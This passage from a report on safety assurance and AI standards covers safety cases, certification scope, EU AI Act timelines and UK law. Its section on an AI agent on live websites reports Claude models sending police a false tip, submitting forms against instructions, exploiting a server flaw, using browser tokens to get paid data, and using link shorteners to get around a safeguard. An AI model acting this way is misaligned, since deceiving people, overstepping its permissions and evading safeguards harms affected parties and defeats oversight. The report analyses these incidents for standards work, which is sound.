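P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 ∧ sw = 1)]

Here "rad = 1" means warning-level radiation and "sw = 1" means Caution mode. The formula requires that, with probability 1, both occur together at least once. A robot that slowed down for the first warning and ignored every later one would satisfy it. Automatically rebuilding the argument keeps the result current but does not correct the formula, so someone who understands both the English requirement and the mathematics has to compare them.

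### Bias and independent review

The developer usually writes the assurance case and benefits if others accept it. Hawkins and colleagues point out that automotive engineers judge whether a driverless car's risk is acceptable, while its occupants and other road users bear that risk. They ask developers to document and communicate the basis for the judgement, but this does not give the people at risk a say in it.

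Confirmation bias can distort an assurance case even if the developer is honest. A team that sets out to show that a scanner detects people will tend to collect examples of it doing so. The team may run 300 successful trials with people standing upright and never test the scanner with a patient lying on the floor.

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a conventional aircraft, a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. An outside adviser had supported the case without reading the reports behind it.

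Independent review is still the natural remedy, but the reviewer needs enough time, expertise and access to the evidence to challenge the case. Neither SACE nor UL 4600 guarantees a review from outside the company. SACE suggests independent review as one way to validate the list of hazardous scenarios. UL 4600 does not require a third-party assessor, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. A hospital that receives a safety case should therefore ask who reviewed it and what they changed.

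Another remedy is to put counter-arguments into the case. If the case claims that the scanner detects people, a reviewer could add that it may miss somebody lying below its beam, behind glass or under a blanket. The developer then has to answer each objection with evidence or narrow the claim. SACE similarly marks points where the developer must justify confidence in part of the argument, such as the completeness of the hazard list. The objections will probably be better if an outside engineer writes them before reading the developer's answers.

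### Combining confidence in different evidence

Even an unbiased reviewer may struggle to decide how much confidence the whole case deserves. Suppose the main claim depends on ten smaller claims, and the reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If one shared problem would make all ten false, that probability could be as high as 95%. If no two could be false at once, it would be 50%.

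Evidence is harder to combine when it is of different kinds, as with a car that must stop for pedestrians. An expert's opinion may come without a figure, and a second proof about a delivery robot's decisions does not make up for weak evidence about its brakes.

Abeywickrama and colleagues list several proposed methods for calculating confidence but have not tested any of them. Bayesian networks combine probabilities using stated relationships between claims. Dempster–Shafer theory distinguishes evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. Baconian methods track how many reasons for doubt the developer has eliminated. The team suggests reopening a claim when its confidence score falls below a threshold such as 0.95. In the ten-claim example, every claim could stay at this threshold while confidence in the whole case was only 50%.

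A defender can reply that an assurance case does not need a single score. Reviewers can identify the weakest claim, ask for better evidence and list the doubts that remain. This is a good way to decide what to test next, but it is less helpful for deciding when to stop testing, because somebody still has to judge whether the remaining doubts are acceptable.

There is little direct evidence on whether assurance cases improve safety. The Nimrod crash shows that a bad case can give false reassurance, but not how often good ones prevent accidents. Comparing accident rates would be difficult because serious accidents are rare and an industry that adopts safety cases may change its training or regulation at the same time. The RoboChart and continuous-assurance studies tested whether their tools work, and the RoboChart study also measured how long its tools take.

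A smaller experiment would be easier. Researchers could plant ten faults in the evidence for a delivery robot, then give one group of reviewers an assurance case and another group the same material in ordinary test reports. If the first group found more of the faults in the same time, that would be some evidence that the structure of an assurance case helps reviewers.

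## What a certificate covers and what force it has in law

A certifier who accepts the delivery robot's assurance case may issue a certificate. What the hospital can conclude from it depends on whether the certifier examined the robot, the way its developer works, or how the company is run. The law determines whether the developer needed a certificate, and it changed a good deal in 2026.

### Products, processes and organisations

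A product certificate covers a particular model of robot. A laboratory might measure its stopping distance and contact force, and a certifier would compare the figures with ISO 13482. A process certificate covers how the developer builds robots, for example whether engineers analyse hazards and trace each requirement to a test. An organisation certificate covers the company's management, including how it assigns responsibility, trains its staff and responds to mistakes.

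The table shows where the main AI standards fit.

| Document | What it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation: how a company manages the AI it develops or uses | Published in 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The bodies that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in 2025 |
| EN 18286 | Organisation: quality management for the EU's AI Act | Published in July 2026 |
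| ISO/PAS 8800 | Process and product: safety of AI in road vehicles | Published in 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Process and product: AI and functional safety | Published in 2024, as a report without requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | The three-part successor to TR 5469 | In preparation when last listed, in mid-2026 |

According to *Information technology*, a project page from DIN, Germany's standards body, ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for setting up, running and continually improving an AI management system. It applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, whatever its size. ISO/IEC 42006 covers the auditors, including the knowledge of AI they need.

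ISO/PAS 8800 applies more directly to the machine. It covers errors in a vehicle's AI components that could make the vehicle behave dangerously, and addresses those components from safety requirements and training data through testing to monitoring on the road.

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system working correctly, such as a sensor that stops a motor. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), distinguishes three ways AI can be involved. On the delivery robot, a neural network might detect people so that the robot stops for them, which makes AI part of the safety function. A network might instead steer while an ordinary bumper switch cuts the motor, so that conventional technology protects against the AI's failures. Or AI might have written the braking software, which then runs without any AI. The network in the first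 design needs far stronger evidence than the one in the second, because nothing else will stop the robot.

According to BSI, TS 22440 keeps the same scope and adds how security threats can affect safety. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* records that voting on the committee draft of TS 22440's third part closed on 11 April 2026.

BSI's AI committee, ART/1, follows most of this work. BSI's *ART/1* describes the committee's role as mirroring the international AI committee (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42) and the European one (CEN-CENELEC JTC 21), and producing some purely British documents. In June 2026 it had 110 projects in progress and 45 published documents, making it much busier than the robotics committee. It also helps write standards that carry legal weight in the EU, although the UK has left.

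ART/1's list shows "BS ISO/IEC 42001:2023" as withdrawn on 25 March 2026, which could mislead anyone drafting a contract. BSI seems to have replaced it with a European adoption, BS EN ISO/IEC 42001, so the management standard is still in use.

### A certified company with an unsafe robot

Suppose the delivery robot's maker applies for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Auditors spend three days reading its AI policy, interviewing staff and examining project records. They find that the company has assessed the robot's risks, recorded that its camera software often misses people lying on the floor, assigned the problem to a named manager and scheduled a review for March. The company gets its certificate, but in February, before the review, the robot runs over the hand of a patient who has fallen out of bed.

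This could happen without anyone breaking the standard. The auditors checked whether the company finds and manages its risks, but they did not test the robot. The standard does not set a minimum detection rate for using a robot, though the auditors might object that the company should have withdrawn this one at once. A disorganised start-up could fail the same audit even if its robot were so slow and soft that it never hurt anyone.

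The certificate still has some value, because a company that keeps a list of known faults is more likely to fix them, and the hospital can ask to see the list. The hospital should also read the certificate's scope, since a company can choose to certify only one department, such as the team behind its customer-service chatbot. ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, forbids companies to put the certification mark on a product, because buyers would take it as a statement about the product.

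### Learned components

Even a product certificate is hard to base on good evidence when a robot's abilities come from training. An engineer who writes a braking routine starts with a specification, and a certifier can check the routine against it. To train a robot to recognise people, the developer instead collects, say, 10,000 labelled photographs, which take the place of a written specification of what a person looks like to a camera. The photographs may leave open whether the robot should count a training dummy or a child under a blanket as a person.

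The choice of photographs also affects what a test score means. If 20 of 10,000 test images show wheelchair users, software that misses every one of them can still score 99.8%, and a certifier who sees only the score would not notice the failure. Adding 500 photographs of wheelchairs and retraining may fix this, but retraining can change how the network responds to any image, so the developer also has to check that it still recognises people with walking frames.

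Formal methods can help with one narrow question. ART/1's published documents include a standard on using them to assess the robustness of neural networks, BS ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023, according to AI Standards Hub. A typical robustness property takes an image x in which the network f has found a person, and considers every image x′ that differs only slightly from it:

if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then f(x′) = f(x)

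If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, a proof establishes that the network will still detect the person after any combination of pixel changes of up to 1% of the brightness range. There are too many combinations to test them all.

But the property covers very little of what happens on a ward. If the camera moves slightly, pixels along the edge of a white coat may jump from 0.2 to 0.8, which is 60 times the permitted change. A photograph of a patient lying down differs even more from one of a patient standing up. Robustness also does not mean the answer is right, since a network that reports "no person" for every image is perfectly robust.

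Even if the developer could prove that the network recognises everyone within five metres, the robot might still hit somebody because the lens is dirty or because another program discards the detection as a duplicate. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables, for which engineers verified the neural networks that interpret sonar images. The engineers also verified parts of the complete control loop separately, checked their models in simulation, and used calculations during the mission to allow for uncertainty about the surroundings.

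This makes the second of TR 5469's arrangements attractive wherever it is possible. If a simple bumper switch can stop the robot before it does harm, the certifier can concentrate on the switch. The arrangement does not help when the harm comes from the robot failing to notice something, such as a patient who needs help.

### Changes after approval

Suppose the certified version of the camera software and its replacement each miss ten of the 10,000 people in the test images, so their scores are identical. If the ten people the new version misses are all children, the robot has become more dangerous on a children's ward. A certifier would notice this by comparing the two versions' results image by image, but not by checking only that the score has not fallen.

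Continued learning is harder to certify than a software update, because there may be no new version to compare with the old one. Two robots that leave the factory with the same software can behave differently after a month in different hospitals. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal from a robotics company, argues that a single assessment is not enough for a robot designed to change. It also objects to treating a robot's ability to do a task as permission to do it. Under its scheme, a permission covers one robot, one kind of task and one site, and robots that learn more freely are allowed less autonomy. A near miss or minor injury automatically suspends the permission.

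This resembles the licensure idea discussed earlier, but it sets numerical limits. For one kind of work in an institution, a robot needs at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in 400 hours. Meeting this limit is weak evidence, because a robot that really needed 1.2 interventions per 100 hours, nearly five times the limit, would pass about one time in 20. Eide and Holt say that their figures are proposals without empirical validation, and their company would benefit if others adopted the scheme.

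EU law takes a simpler approach to change. Under the AI Act, changes to a system as it learns do not trigger a new assessment if the provider describes them in advance and the original assessment covers them. This could work for a robot that updates its map of the wards, but it is harder to see how anyone could describe in advance what a camera network will learn.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, a company that sells the first unit of a high-risk model before the rules take effect can go on selling identical units afterwards without meeting them. A significant design change ends this exemption. For example, if a lift with AI-timed doors first goes on sale in July 2028, a month before the deadline, the maker could still be selling it unchanged in 2035. If engineers found a way to make the doors safer in 2030, the improvement might require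 a full assessment, so the rule gives the maker a reason not to make it. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

### How a standard gains legal force in the EU

The European Commission can ask the European standards bodies to write a standard in support of a law. If the Commission accepts the standard and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. A company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume the company has met the legal requirements the standard covers. The company may use another method, but must then show that the method meets those requirements.

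This system has run badly late for the AI Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed a first deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. The amending regulation cites the missing standards as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk AI. The rules for listed uses, such as recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months.

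By October 2026 the EU had only one harmonised standard for AI, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. It has had legal effect since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management. A company that follows it therefore gets no presumption that its product is accurate or robust, which other articles require. Standards for AI products are still in preparation.

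An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give even this presumption, and no IEEE standard or BSI guide has the status of a harmonised standard under the AI Act. A company that has a certificate need not start again, however. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) mentions a mapping between the Act's obligations and an existing ISO/IEC 42001 system.

Robots mostly come under a different law, the Machinery Regulation, which is due to replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. Until this year, the AI Act was also going to apply to them directly. The amending regulation instead requires the Commission to add the AI Act's safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, with effect by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP explains that, in principle, a manufacturer will then need only one conformity assessment, where it might have needed two. Until there are AI standards for machinery, manufacturers can rely on those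 for the AI Act, currently only the one on quality management.

A robot's AI counts as high-risk only if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a safety component, meaning that it is intended to prevent harm or that its failure would endanger people or property. The delivery robot's software for detecting people clearly qualifies. A program that only finds the quickest route may not, unless its failure could hurt somebody.

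Second, the product must be of a kind that the Machinery Regulation lists for assessment by an outside body. According to the UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), products in Part A of the list always need outside assessment. Manufacturers of products in Part B can assess their own products if they follow a harmonised standard that covers the relevant requirements, so publishing a standard can reduce outside scrutiny. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a high-risk product remains high-risk even if its manufacturer assesses it.

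Part A includes safety components that use machine learning and have wholly or partly "self-evolving behaviour". A camera network that keeps learning on the ward fits this description, but one that stopped learning when it left the factory may not. In that case, nobody outside the company would have to assess the robot unless it is on the list for another reason. The department expects relatively few machines to count as high-risk for now.

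### Britain, and industries with their own regulators

The Machinery Regulation applies in Northern Ireland but not in Great Britain, where rules from 2008 remain in force. The government intends to update those rules in line with the EU's. Great Britain still accepts machines that meet EU safety requirements, so a manufacturer can sell the same robot throughout the UK. The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, and in August 2026 the government had not decided whether to accept the EU's view that the Act should apply in Northern Ireland.

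Great Britain has a specific law for self-driving vehicles, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Before a vehicle can legally drive itself, the government must authorise it and a named company must take responsibility for how it drives. The Act also requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer overall.

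Matching careful drivers is a stricter test than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. If careful drivers have half as many crashes as the average, a vehicle that equals the average has twice as many as the test allows. The Act does not give a figure, so somebody has to estimate how often careful drivers crash.

The Act deals with change better than a one-off certificate would, because the responsible company must ensure that the vehicle continues to meet the test, and the government can suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation. The government began gathering evidence for the safety principles in June 2025 and planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. BSI's documents on operating domains and minimum-risk manoeuvres could support a company's case for authorisation, but they become binding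 only if the authorisation rules refer to them.

Nuclear and aviation regulators decide for themselves what weight a standard has. The US nuclear regulator endorsed IEEE 1012, while the UK regulator mainly sets goals and expects operators to justify in a safety case how they meet them. The EU's amending regulation leaves aviation's own approval system in place, but requires the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components.

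### A hard case: an AI agent on live websites

Most of the documents described so far were written with moving machines in mind. An AI agent that uses websites is also an autonomous system, and it can affect people who never agreed to deal with it.

On 9 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during testing and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several cases:

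- Claude Haiku 4.5, working through example tasks on randomly chosen pages, sent a Philadelphia police site a false tip about an unsolved homicide. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page described no suspect.
- In another test, the same model had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted forms several times because it expected a further confirmation page.
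- Claude Mythos Preview met an error in a university's analysis tool, found a security flaw in a script on the server, and used it to run commands and finish the calculation.
- Claude Mythos 5 used access tokens that websites send to visitors' browsers to obtain public data for which the owners charge a fee.

Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, and the police had marked the tip as spam. The cases still test the standards well because they involve different kinds of failure. The instructions for the police task prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms, so a requirement was missing. In the second case the requirement existed, but the model was wrong about what the button would do. A proof that the agent never knowingly makes a final submission would have been correct but would not have prevented this failure.

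The table considers which documents could apply to the police tip.

| Document | Does it cover a web agent? | What it could have added |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 1012 | Yes, as software | A hazard analysis that includes "submits a real form" |
| IEEE 7001 | Yes, it includes software-only systems | The agent identifies itself as a machine, and a log records its reasons |
| IEEE 7009 | Probably, as it covers autonomous systems in general | A safe response to doubt, such as stopping before any action that nobody can undo |
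| BS 8611 | Doubtful, since the 2016 edition excluded software-only systems | Deception as a recognised hazard |
| ISO 34503 and IEEE 2846 | No, they concern road vehicles | By analogy, a list of permitted sites and actions |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | It covers the company | Somebody responsible for checking what agents have done |

IEEE 7001 applies surprisingly well. A tip in which the agent says it "recalls seeing" a suspect plainly breaks the standard's rule against passing for a human, but the agent could still comply with the standard as a whole if it had a good user manual.

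The management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, would have helped least. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, and the incidents do not show that the auditors were wrong to award it. The company had records of what its models did, but it did not find the tip the model sent on 18 July until 28 September, 72 days later. The Philadelphia police called the delay unacceptable. IEEE's draft P7009.1 may eventually address this problem, as it concerns what operators do when a system in service behaves anomalously.

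A runtime monitor could have blocked the submissions. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, Anthropic has since tested automatic blocking tools on the reported cases, and they stopped all of them. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the tools' developers could have known the cases, and testing on new kinds of action would be better.

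Monitoring an agent is also harder than monitoring brakes, because an agent may find a way around the monitor. Several Claude models used link-shortening services to get around a length limit that Anthropic had put on some web tools as a safeguard. When an agent's attempts to finish a task can defeat a safeguard, an assessor cannot treat failures of the agent and the safeguard as independent. Anthropic is correcting training environments that rewarded models for working around restrictions, and has cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable.

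EU law might not treat such an agent as high-risk. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that under the draft guidelines, classification depends on the provider's intended purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists high-risk uses such as marking exams, sorting job applications and scoring credit, but does not list using websites. The same agent would be high-risk if a company sold it for sorting job applications. The draft guidelines would treat several linked agents as one system. The provider of a high-risk agent would still normally assess it without an outside body, because biometric systems are the only listed uses for which the amending regulation provides outside assessors. The Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models behind such agents, but the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for those models by October 2026.

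Standards bodies have started some relevant work. Eide and Holt mention IEEE P3777, a project on benchmarks and performance measures for AI agents, but say that neither it nor related IEEE projects yet produce an assessment that could support a certificate. ART/1's list includes a published specification on keeping automated AI systems controllable, a proposal on logging, and a document on verification and validation analysis that had reached the approval stage. The EU has created a category for outside assessors that covers "emerging AI technologies", including agentic AI. None of this work yet sets a limit on how often an agent may submit a form by mistake.

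Governments are already responding to AI incidents. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, writes that on the day of Anthropic's report, US officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November the European Commission questioned Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents.

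### Too early or too late

The case for waiting is that nobody yet knows the best way to verify an agent or a learned component. A committee that wrote a standard now might require today's robustness proofs, and companies would spend their money proving that tiny changes in brightness do no harm. A presumption of conformity adds to the pressure to use the required method, because a company that tries a better one has to defend it while its competitors only have to follow the standard. Standards are also slow to revise, as the latest edition of IEEE 1012 showed, and a web agent from even two years ago is a poor guide to what later ones can do.

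EU law set requirements for high-risk AI before companies had an agreed way to show that they met them, and legislators postponed the requirements. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the delay does not solve the problem, because the law demands too much of high-risk systems and the amendments are mostly cosmetic. If that is right, finishing the standards will not be enough. Rushing them is also risky if outsiders cannot see how the committees reach their decisions. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

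Separating what a standard requires developers to show from how they show it narrows the disagreement between the two sides. A committee could already require a company to state in advance what an agent may do without permission, keep a record of what it did, identify which version was assessed, and tell outsiders promptly when the agent affects them. None of these requirements depends on a particular technique. The methods for detecting a bad action could go into a technical specification or a BSI Flex document, which committees can replace more quickly. For example, a requirement to review records of live internet use within a week would not have specified how Anthropic should find the false police tip, but it would have made a 72-day delay a clear failure to comply.
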